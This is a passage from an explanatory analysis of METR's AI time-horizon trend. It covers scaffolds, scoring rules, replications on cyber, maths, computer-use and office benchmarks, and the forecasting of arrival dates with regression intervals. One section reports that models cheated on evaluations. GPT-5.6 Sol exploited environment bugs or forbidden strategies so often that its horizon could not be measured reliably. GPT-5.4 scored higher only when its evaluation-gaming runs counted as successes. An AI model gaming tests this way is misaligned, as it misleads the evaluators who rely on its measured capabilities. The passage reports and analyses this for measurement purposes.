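More computing power might help if the scaffold used it differently. More than 80% of the successful runs in the 2025 paper cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would charge, so there was plenty of room to spend more. For example, the scaffold could let the model attempt a task several times and submit the best attempt, which Kwa and colleagues say has substantially improved results on some of these tasks.

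Repeated attempts help only on tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. For GPT-5, these were about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it could always pick out a correct attempt, its success rate on tasks near its horizon would rise from about a half to two thirds. With a β of 1, that would double its horizon. In practice the gain would be smaller, because models often misjudge whether their solutions are correct.

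### When a shortfall changes the slope

The effect of all these choices on the trend depends on whether they affect old and new AI models equally. Suppose

measured horizon = s × best achievable horizon

where s is the share of a model's potential that the test brings out. Like a constant error in the human times, the same s for every model leaves the slope unchanged. If s rises over time, the measured horizon grows faster than the potential one, and if s falls, it grows more slowly.

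GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have horizons of 3.5 and 320 minutes on TH1.1 and were released 986 days apart. Between the two, the horizon doubled 6.5 times, or once every 151 days on average.

| Change | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 minutes | 320 minutes | 151 days |
| Both horizons 50% longer | 5.25 minutes | 480 minutes | 151 days |
| Only the newest 50% longer | 3.5 minutes | 480 minutes | 139 days |
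| Only the oldest 50% longer | 5.25 minutes | 320 minutes | 166 days |

In the five-model fit used earlier, the same increase for Opus 4.5 shortens the doubling time only from 151 to 144 days, because the other four models also determine the slope. The effect is larger over a shorter period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 113 days, and a 50% longer horizon for Opus 4.5 would shorten that to 91 days.

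Changing the evaluation software produces a small error of this kind. GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon was measured with Vivaria, and Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon with Inspect. On the new suite, switching to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 6 minutes to 5. If it had lowered GPT-4's by the same proportion, the doubling time in the two-model example would be about 146 days.

### Partial credit and guessing

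Scoring rules can similarly affect some models more than others. When Kwa and colleagues used graded scores instead of passes and failures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours, about twice its usual value. They think graded scoring makes better use of the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks but overstates recent models' horizons, because an average score of 0.5 is easier to reach than matching human performance in half of all runs. It probably also makes the trend too steep, since long tasks more often have graded scores and only strong models benefit from partial credit on them.

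Some SWAA tasks are multiple-choice, with a 25% chance of a correct guess, and METR does not adjust its curve for this. Only GPT-2 and GPT-3, at the early end of the trend, are weak enough for guessing to matter, and Kwa and colleagues found no meaningful effect on their results.

### Runs that involve cheating

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. METR normally counts confirmed cheating as a failure.

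This rule made little difference for most of the series. But METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct, so its estimates for this model range widely.

A model that attempts a task six times might succeed honestly twice, fail honestly once and cheat three times. Its success rate is 33% if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 67% if METR discards them, and 83% if METR counts them as successes. Counting them as failures assumes that the model would have failed without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded. Discarding them assumes that it would have succeeded as often as it did in the honest runs. If the model cheats in all six runs, its success rate is 0% if they count as failures and 100% if they count as successes, and discarding them leaves no data.

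The next table gives METR's three estimates and shows how each would change a trend line. The fits add GPT-5.6 Sol, dated to METR's post of 26 June, to the six-model example. Before that addition, the doubling time is 144 days if GPT-4 is included and 109 days if GPT-4 is left out.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | Doubling time with GPT-4 | Doubling time without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
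| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 149 days | 137 days |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 127 days | 87 days |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours (entered as 270) | not given | 115 days | 69 days |

The choice of scoring rule changes the recent doubling time by a factor of two and determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol is included in the trend fit. METR's standard rule gives it a horizon of 11.3 hours. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, that is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.6 Sol would not count as a frontier model and would be left out of the fit. Under either of the other rules, it would set a record by a wide margin.

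METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour estimate depends on how many cheating runs METR detected, and its calculation treats each of those runs as evidence that the model couldn't do the task. The 71-hour estimate lacks results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so its interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The estimate above 270 hours includes solutions that broke the rules and is far beyond the task lengths the suite can measure.

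METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how much a model cheats. Two laboratories could therefore get different horizons for the same AI model on the same tasks because one worded its instructions more strictly.

METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities using other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.) This is a sensible way to assess one model, but it can't supply a new point for the trend line, because a horizon chosen to fit the trend would make the trend look more regular than it is.

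If cheating becomes more common, counting it as failure will increasingly understate recent models' horizons, while counting it as success will overstate them. GPT-5.4 may be an earlier case. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that its horizon was 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if runs that exploited the test counted as successes. These figures are tentative because the article is labelled as AI-generated.

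METR's November 2026 evaluations offer a rough check on GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Astra came out about ten weeks after METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, so counting back from 40 hours at that rate gives about 26 hours for a frontier model in late June. This is only a trend value on a different set of tasks, but it makes a horizon of over 270 hours very unlikely. The intervals for the other two estimates both include 26 hours, so we can't use it to decide whether METR should have counted the cheating runs as failures or discarded them.

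## Do other benchmarks give the same trend?

Every check so far has varied one part of METR's own measurement. Researchers have also fitted trends to benchmarks that METR didn't build, where the tasks, the human times and the scoring rules all differ. Nearly all of these fits show exponential growth, but their doubling times range from 70 days to 20 months.

### What a replication needs

To measure a horizon on another benchmark, a researcher needs to know roughly how long each task takes a skilled person, and longer tasks have to be harder for AI. To get a doubling time, the researcher also needs results for several AI models released over several years. These results are often difficult to get because developers withdraw old models.

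In July 2025, METR staff used published results to estimate horizons from nine existing benchmarks. They tested whether longer tasks were harder, and excluded a benchmark if, for more than half of the AI models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 (METR, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). METR writes this threshold as β = 0.25, apparently because it counts length in doublings. The threshold is β = 0.36 in the success-curve formula given earlier, which uses natural logarithms.

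On a benchmark right at the threshold, an AI model's 80% horizon would be nearly 50 times shorter than its 50% horizon. Small changes in performance would also change the horizon a lot. If the model's success rate near its horizon rose from 50% to 52%, the horizon would grow by 25%, compared with 10% on METR's suite.

On video benchmarks, success depended only weakly on video length. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Long irrelevant stretches of video could have hidden the effect of length, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of the video each question depends on. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling of the relevant length, with a 95%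 interval that included zero, compared with about 7 points on METR's own suite. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't take more steps to answer than questions about short ones.

A benchmark can also stop showing a clear link between success and human time as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, weaker models did worse on questions that take humans longer, but the best models did almost as well on the long questions as on the short ones. METR left out individual results where the link was this weak, so the horizons it could not measure were those of the strongest models.

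Many benchmarks have only one published overall score per AI model, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. For these benchmarks, METR assumes the average slope from its own suite (0.6 in base-2 logarithms, or 0.87 in natural logarithms) and finds the horizon that would produce the observed score, given the task lengths.

If the assumed slope β is wrong, the fitted trend is wrong too. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, and the true β is 1.5. An AI model that scores 20% then has a horizon of 14 minutes, and one that scores 80% has a horizon of 4 hours 12 minutes. With the assumed β of 0.87, the same scores give horizons of 9 minutes and 6 hours 45 minutes. The estimated horizon therefore doubles 5.5 times between the two models instead of 4.1 times, which makes the fitted doubling time a quarter too short.

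METR found this effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a much steeper slope than METR's suite. For maths contests and science questions, METR's approximate estimates also gave a steeper trend than its detailed ones, though for other reasons. METR's doubling times from overall scores are therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend interpreting horizons alongside diagnostic plots that help readers judge whether the horizons are valid, especially for new benchmarks. Even in METR's suite, task length hardly affects difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, and all the tasks in a smaller benchmark could fall in such a range.

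### Software issues

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues replicated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues mentioned earlier. They combined published AI scores with annotators' estimates of how long each issue would take. On this benchmark, the horizon doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. On METR's own suite, the doubling time for AI models from 2024 was 143 days.

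The gap may come from the annotators' time estimates, which underestimated contractors' times much more for easy issues than for hard ones. Weak AI models mostly solve easy issues, so their horizons come out too short, which makes the growth look too fast.

The six issues that METR's baseliners attempted give a rough idea of the size of this effect. By the annotators' categories, the hard issues should take 31 times as long as the easy ones, but they took the baseliners only four times as long. In the earlier formula for length-dependent errors, this gives a γ of about 2.5, which would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to about 170. Six issues are too few for a precise correction, but a γ of 2 would be enough to close the gap. The SWE-bench result is therefore good evidence of rapid exponential growth, but weak evidence that progress was faster than on METR's suite.

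### Offensive cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the most replications. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) tested nine AI models on 552 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from one-line terminal commands to hacking contests that took the winning team 25 hours. He found that the horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019 and was about six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, roughly a tenth of METR's figure for software.

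Peters, a software engineer, called this a rough research note. Only the 40 tasks from one of the benchmarks, CyBench, had recorded human times, and he estimated most of the other times with help from an AI model. Each AI model attempted each task once, and the small o4-mini came out slightly ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he attributed to noise. He was also nearly certain that many of the tasks had been in the models' training data.

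The human times came from the first team to solve each problem in an international contest. These are probably much shorter than an ordinary professional's time, and Peters agreed with a commenter that this could be a significant reason for the short horizons. It could also affect the slope, because he used the contest times to estimate the lengths of the medium and long tasks but not the shortest ones. If the long tasks look too short relative to the short ones, the true doubling time is less than five months.

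Lyptus Research measured cyber task horizons on 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, including the five used in Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025). Ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, the doubling time was 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours, above both trend lines.

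The two cyber studies share an author, a method and five benchmarks, yet the estimated doubling time since 2019 rose from 5 months in the first to 9.8 months in the second. Most of the change probably comes from the horizons estimated for the oldest AI models. Peters's first trend line, extended back to GPT-2, gives a horizon of about 0.04 seconds, although his shortest task took half a second. In the Lyptus study, GPT-2's horizon was 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). Growth from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours is 8.6 doublings in six to seven years, or one every nine to ten months.

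GPT-2 can't do any realistic hacking task, so its horizon depends entirely on how a study treats tasks that take people a few seconds. The trend since 2024 doesn't have this problem. Neither study includes a 2023 model, so neither can show when growth sped up.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of cyber tasks and its own timings, including human experts' times on over a third of the tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports 80% horizons, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for both 50% and 80% horizons. In February 2026, it shortened this estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024.

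The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single AI model was left out. That variation is much smaller than the revision from 8 to 4.7 months over a single winter. A leave-one-out range shows whether one model determines the slope, but it gives little indication of how the slope will change when new models are added.

Two new models that arrived soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The suite therefore has the same ceiling problem as METR's, at a shorter task length.

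Epoch AI's index of cyber capability, which combines scores from many benchmarks, is a separate check on the jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. On AISI's trend, seven months is about 1.5 doublings. Epoch AI also notes that Mythos Preview has two versions, an early one and a much stronger one from April. METR tested an early version, and AISI's latest results come from a newer one, so their horizons aren't directly comparable.

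### Token budgets in the cyber studies

AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task and Lyptus allows 2 million in its main results, far less than the 8 to 16 million METR allows for recent AI models. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus has measured since 2024.

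AISI keeps the token cap low so that it can compare results over time. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. Cost is not the reason for the low cap, since runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average in AISI's other tests.

However, AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, so a constant cap holds them back more than it does older models. Measured growth is then slower than growth in what the models could achieve, which probably biases the cyber doubling times upward. METR's larger budgets may partly explain why its recent trend is faster than the cyber trends.

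### Computer use

METR estimated horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface from two benchmarks: OSWorld, where the AI model works from screenshots, and WebArena, where it works from the text structure of web pages. In March 2025, the best of these horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind. This is consistent with the size of the gap, since 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months.

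OSWorld found that 75% of the failures it examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. Better tools could narrow the gap quickly if inaccurate clicking were the main problem, but models also did badly on WebArena, where they don't need to find a point on a screenshot.

METR considers these estimates very uncertain. It had only an overall score for OSWorld and had to assume the slope, so it couldn't check whether longer tasks were harder for AI. It estimated human times by dividing the lengths of OSWorld's demonstrations by the human participants' 72% success rate. The leaderboard scores also come from many different scaffolds. A constant error in the times wouldn't change the doubling time, but a change in scaffolds over the years could.

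### Science, maths and driving

Horizons mostly grew faster on METR's other benchmarks than in its long-run trend. In mid-2025, horizons for science questions, maths contests and programming were 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. On METR's own suite they were doubling about every four months, in the middle of this range. None of the benchmarks showed growth slower than exponential.

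The task horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR used a different method to estimate it. The software also isn't a language model, so it didn't benefit from the same advances.

For some benchmarks, the human times are little more than educated guesses. One of the fastest trends, doubling about every three months, comes from practice versions of the AIME, a three-hour American maths exam with 15 questions. Thomas Kwa, who had taken the exam four times, estimated how long test-takers should spend on each question, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. METR then divided each time by the share of strong students who would get the question right, which Kwa estimated at 98% for the first question and 10% for the last. This made the longest time 49 times the shortest.

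This adjustment is reasonable because a question that nine out of ten strong students fail is harder than its solving time suggests. But it accounts for most of the growth rate. If length rose steadily from question to question in both versions, the unadjusted times would give a doubling time of about seven months instead of three. METR doesn't make this adjustment on its main suite.

METR also warns that the choice of benchmarks could favour areas where progress is fast. Benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and their creators may choose areas where they expect progress soon. The comparison leaves out most of the skills of nurses and managers, for example. Growth rates from existing benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about slower fields.

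### Project Euler

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, applied METR's formula to problems from Project Euler, a website of maths problems that participants solve by programming. They took 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026 and used existing results for 25 configurations of AI models. The website records how long after publication each user first submits the correct answer, and Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human time for each problem.

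The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A line through the seven record-setting models gave a doubling time of about 75 days. Holmes and Schmitt present this as a descriptive statistic, not a law of progress.

Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly influences the slope. It succeeded in only 15% of its attempts, and o4-mini, released three weeks later, had a horizon four times as long. A line fitted to the other six models has a doubling time of about 90 days. Only three or four problems are longer than the horizons of the strongest models, and the 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours.

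Holmes and Schmitt also tested how much the horizon depends on who counts as the human baseline:

| Solvers used for the human time | Average problem | GPT-5.4's horizon | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest only | 0.26 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Fastest 5 | 0.43 hours | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Fastest 10 | 0.62 hours | 7.2 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Fastest 50 | 3.25 hours | 107 hours | 37.5 hours |

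Each user's time starts when the problem is published, even if they begin it later, so slower solvers' times are partly waiting time. Using the fastest five is a sensible compromise, but they are an elite group, which makes the horizons shorter than METR's.

The choice of baseline also affects the slope, because it lengthens some horizons more than others. Moving from the fastest 5 solvers to the fastest 50 makes the average problem 7.6 times longer, but GPT-5.4's horizon 25 times longer. Treated as a length-dependent error, this would shorten the doubling time to roughly 50 to 65 days. Using the fastest solver instead of the fastest five matters much less.

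Scaffolds have a similarly large effect on individual models' horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose from 34 to 86 minutes in a scaffold with a more elaborate solving loop, and Grok 4 Fast's rose from 19 to 104. Holmes and Schmitt left these versions out of the trend and noted that the comparison isn't controlled. Some of the fastest human solvers may also have used AI tools, especially on the latest problems. That would make the recorded times, and therefore the horizons, too short, mostly for new models, since the older ones never attempted the latest problems.

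### Office work

All the benchmarks above come from technical fields or driving. Clark also describes *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, in which Mertens and colleagues at MIT studied about 3,000 text-based tasks from an American database of occupations. Workers who do these tasks in their jobs evaluated AI output 17,000 times.

The success rate fell surprisingly slowly with task length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the 50% horizon of frontier models grew from between three and four hours to one week, and their 70% horizon grew from one minute to one hour. Over those 15 months, the 50% horizon doubled every 4.3 months, if a week means 40 working hours, and the 70% horizon doubled every 2.5 months.

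Clark reads this as support for METR's broad trend, and 4.3 months is close to METR's recent doubling times. But the same figures imply a β of about 0.16 in 2024 and 0.23 in 2025, well below 0.36, the threshold under which METR says tasks don't have a meaningful time horizon.

When the success rate barely depends on task length, a moderate rise in the success rate produces a large increase in the horizon. At a β of 0.23, the success rate on 3.5-hour tasks rose only from 50% to about 64% while the horizon grew 11-fold, from 3.5 hours to one week. The study's overall success rates and its forecast that most tasks will reach 80% to 95% by 2029 are more informative than its horizons. That forecast is for work of minimally sufficient quality, so a stricter standard would give lower success rates and shorter horizons.

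### Estimating METR's horizons from other benchmarks

METR takes time to measure a new AI model, so some forecasters estimate its horizon from other benchmark scores in the meantime. One forecaster tried this in February 2026 for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The forecaster started from Epoch AI's capability index, which uses item response theory to put AI models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. The forecaster added four benchmarks, refitted the scale on all ten, and then related ability on that scale to the logarithm of METR's horizon for eight models from 2025, giving the strongest model about twice the weight of the weakest.

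The first estimate put Claude Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex. The two models had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex did slightly better (65% against 63%). Opus's lead came mainly from its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that had an extremely high difficulty in the fit.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with an even higher ARC-AGI-2 score and results on many other benchmarks. Adding this one model lowered the fit's difficulty estimate for ARC-AGI-2 and raised it for SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, though neither model had changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with an estimated horizon of 11 hours.

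Missing scores make this kind of estimate fragile. Developers choose which results to publish and probably prefer the benchmarks on which their models do best. If two models have few benchmarks in common, their estimated relative ability depends on the fitted difficulty of the other benchmarks. The forecaster distrusted the first result for this reason and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus. METR later measured 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide to show whether the guess was good.

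These estimates aren't independent evidence about the doubling time either. The conversion from benchmark scores to hours comes from METR's horizons, so any error in METR's recent slope carries over into the estimates. The predicted horizons were also longer than any of the eight used in the fit.

### Agreement on the shape and on the rate

The next table lists the replications. Its independence column is based on who made the tasks, timed the people, ran the AI models and fitted the curve.

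| Benchmark | Run by | Period | Longest 50% horizon | Doubling time | Independence from METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Kwa and colleagues | Late 2023 to 2024 | – | About 70 days | Low: outside tasks, times and scores, METR's fit |
| Science, maths, programming | METR | To mid-2025 | 50 to 200+ minutes | 2 to 6 months | Low: outside tasks and scores, some of METR's own times |
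| Computer use | METR | To March 2025 | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Low: outside data, METR's assumed slope |
| Tesla self-driving | METR | To mid-2025 | – | About 20 months | Low: outside data, METR's analysis |
| Cyber, 552 tasks | Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | 6 minutes | About 5 months | Medium: METR's method, own times and runs |
| Cyber, extended | Lyptus Research | 2019 to early 2026 | 3.2 hours | 9.8 months, or 5.7 since 2024 | Medium: as above, with ten experts |
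| Cyber, government suite | AISI | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% horizons only | 4.7 months | High: own tasks, times and runs |
| Project Euler | Holmes and Schmitt | March 2025 to March 2026 | 4.3 hours | About 75 days | High: outside tasks, times and runs |
| Office work | Mertens and colleagues | Mid-2024 to late 2025 | About a week | 4.3 months, from two horizons | High, but length barely predicts success |

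The studies agree that horizons have grown rapidly and that the growth hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that METR's exponential doesn't come from peculiarities of its tasks or baseliners. It is weaker evidence that the growth rate is constant. The SWE-bench and Project Euler trends each cover only about a year, two horizons aren't enough to determine the shape of a curve, and both longer cyber series sped up. The replications also test many of the same AI models, so an advance such as reasoning training would affect all of them at about the same time.

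The doubling times differ by much more than the error ranges of the individual studies, partly because the studies cover different periods. METR's doubling time is 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, so a benchmark that covers only 2025 should give a shorter doubling time than one that starts with GPT-2. METR's horizons for 2025 and early 2026, roughly the period of the Project Euler study, doubled every 109 days in the earlier example, compared with 75 to 90 days on Project Euler.

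The conventions for estimating human times explain another part of the difference between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified and the maths exam, a different but defensible convention would make the doubling time more than twice as long. A single benchmark with estimated human times therefore can't determine the growth rate to within a factor of two.

AISI made the closest comparison. It estimated doubling times for its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks at the same 80% success rate and over roughly the same period, starting with o1-preview. The doubling time was 4.7 months for the cyber tasks and 4.2 months for the software tasks, or 4.0 with Claude Mythos Preview included. The 4.2 months is within the range AISI got when it left out one model at a time. The two organisations used different tasks, timed different people and tested slightly different sets of AI models.

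## How wide are the resulting ranges for arrival dates?

To turn a doubling time into a forecast, a forecaster also needs a starting point and a target:

arrival date = starting date + T × log₂(H/h)

T is the doubling time, h is the horizon on the starting date and H is the target horizon. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from h to H. For example, going from 12 to 96 hours takes three doublings, or 393 days if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

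Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours when Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026. A one-month horizon (167 working hours) was then 3.8 doublings away, and a 2,000-hour horizon, about a working year, was 7.4 doublings away. The next table uses the three doubling times that METR published in January 2026:

| Doubling time | AI models in the fit | 167-hour horizon | 2,000-hour horizon |
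|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The dates for a one-month horizon span 13 months, and those for a one-year horizon span 26.

METR calculated these doubling times before its March 2026 correction, so corrected trend lines should be slightly flatter. In the six-model example, the mistake changed the doubling time by about 2%. A change of that size would delay the dates in the 131-day row by only ten days and three weeks, respectively. The 12-hour starting point already includes the correction.

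### Errors in the starting point and in the slope

If the true starting horizon is half the measured one, the arrival date comes one doubling time later, however far away the target is. A true horizon of 6 hours for Opus 4.6 would therefore delay every date in the 131-day row by 131 days. The corrections discussed earlier mostly put Opus 4.6 at 7 to 9 hours, which would delay those dates by about two to three months.

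An error in the doubling time, by contrast, is repeated in every doubling still to come. If the true doubling time is 196 days and a forecaster uses 131, the forecast date is eight months too early for a one-month horizon and 16 months too early for a one-year horizon.

Uncertainty in the doubling time matters more for longer target horizons. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, this puts a one-month horizon between July 2026 and November 2027, a range of 16 months. METR's interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives a range of only seven months, from March to October 2027. For a one-year horizon, the range from the starting point is still 16 months, but the range from the doubling time grows to 13 months. For even longer horizons, the doubling time is the larger source of uncertainty.

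Newer measurements narrow the range because fewer doublings remain. For example, GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, has a reported horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12 hours with the three doubling times gives 62, 36 and 25 hours for that date, so Astra fits the 131-day line best. Restarting from 40 hours puts the arrival of a one-month horizon between March and October 2027, a range of seven months instead of 13. However, METR measured Astra on a different set of tasks from Opus 4.6, so some of the agreement with the 131-day line could be luck.

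### The sensitivity analysis of 2025

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues tested how much the projected date of a one-month horizon depends on each part of the measurement. They changed the data at random 10,000 times for each source of error, extended the trend line each time, and plotted the spread of the resulting dates:

| Source of error | What changes in each repetition |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Which tasks are in the suite |
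| Runs | Which of an AI model's attempts at each task count |
| AI models | Which models determine the trend line |
| Weighting and regularisation | One of ten combinations of settings, with or without down-weighting large task families |
| Noise in human times | Every task's length, multiplied by a random factor from the observed spread of baseline times |
| 2024–2025 trend only | The fit uses only the seven frontier models from those years |

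The researchers found the uncertainty fairly small because their analysis made a doubling time much longer than eight months look unlikely. Their central estimate for the arrival date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If progress followed the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability would fall in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in that trend because it was based on seven models.

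The paper projects a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031 in its introduction, but its discussion gives a two-year 80% interval, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. In a later METR note, one of the main authors gives the projected date simply as 2030.

The formula roughly reproduces the range. o1 had a 39-minute horizon in December 2024, and reaching one month from there takes eight doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that happens in June 2029, and METR's 95% interval for the doubling time (166 to 240 days) gives July 2028 to March 2030. This range is narrower than the published one even though it covers 95% of the probability instead of 80%, so the published range must include uncertainty from more than the sampling of tasks and runs.

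Each row of the analysis varies one source of error and keeps the others fixed, so no single row shows the total uncertainty. If three independent sources each moved the date by a typical six months, together they would move it by about ten months.

### What the analysis leaves out

The analysis also assumes that the trend stays the same and that the results apply to real work. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty comes from these two assumptions.

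They expected limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat, and training for long sequences of actions to speed it up, unless that training gave only a one-time gain. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon. They therefore had the most reason to doubt the straight line for the last doublings before 167 hours.

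A METR report of 5 November 2026 provides some evidence of such a speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before that, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

If horizons had sped up by the same factor of 1.9, a 131-day doubling time would have shortened to 69 days. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from Opus 4.6's level to about 100 hours by early September, far above the work week reported for Astra. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the benchmark index covers only Anthropic's models, and the models behind the acceleration are unreleased. But the public horizons don't yet support using the 1.9 factor in a forecast.

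The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the current tenfold annual growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If growth returned to the old threefold annual rate at the end of 2026, a one-month horizon would arrive in July 2027 instead of March, and a one-year horizon in October 2029 instead of April 2028. The slowdown would delay the one-month horizon by about three months and the one-year horizon by 17 months.

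### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Even if the trend stays straight, a confidence interval for the slope is too narrow to use as a forecast. It leaves out the uncertainty in the line's height and the scatter of individual AI models above and below the line.

Standard regression theory gives a separate 95% interval for each of these:

slope: b ± t × s/√S

line on date d₀: fitted value ± t × s × √(1/n + (d₀ − d̄)²/S)

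new AI model on date d₀: fitted value ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (d₀ − d̄)²/S)

Here s is the typical distance of the points from the line, n is the number of AI models, d̄ is their average release date, and S measures how widely the dates are spread, as in the leverage formula. The multiplier t is about 2 for a large number of models and 2.78 for six. The third formula, the prediction interval, differs from the second only by the extra 1 under the root, which accounts for the new model's own distance from the line.

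In the six-model example, the doubling time is 144 days, with a 95% interval from 119 to 181 days. A typical model lies 0.44 doublings from the line, or about 35% above it or 26% below it. The formulas give the following horizons for two dates after the newest model in the fit:

| Date | Fitted line | 95% interval for the line | 95% prediction interval for a new AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 20 hours | 11 to 37 hours | 7 to 56 hours |
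| October 2027 | 167 hours | 62 to 450 hours | 45 to 610 hours |

For August 2026, the extra 1 widens the range considerably because the fitted line is still fairly well determined. By October 2027, the term with d₀ has grown, so uncertainty about the slope makes up a larger share of the total.

If only the slope is uncertain, and the line pivots around the average release date, the slope's interval puts the arrival of a one-month horizon between May 2027 and June 2028, a range of 13 months. The prediction interval widens the range to 18 months, from February 2027 to September 2028.

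The fitted line reaches a one-month horizon in October 2027. Starting the arrival formula from Opus 4.6, with the same 144-day doubling time, gives August 2027 because Opus 4.6 lies half a doubling above the line, which is at about 8 hours on the model's release date. Starting from the newest record-setter assumes that its lead over the trend will last. If part of that lead is measurement error or luck, the line is the better starting point.

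These formulas assume a straight trend and independent errors. The errors of AI models tested on the same tasks are correlated, so the intervals are only approximate. Kwa and colleagues agree that a prediction interval for a long-term forecast may need to be very wide. They point to a random-growth model that the economist David Roodman fitted to the history of the world economy. That model can reach infinity and has very large uncertainties. They discuss possible changes in the trend but don't estimate their effect.

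### Dates for different trend shapes

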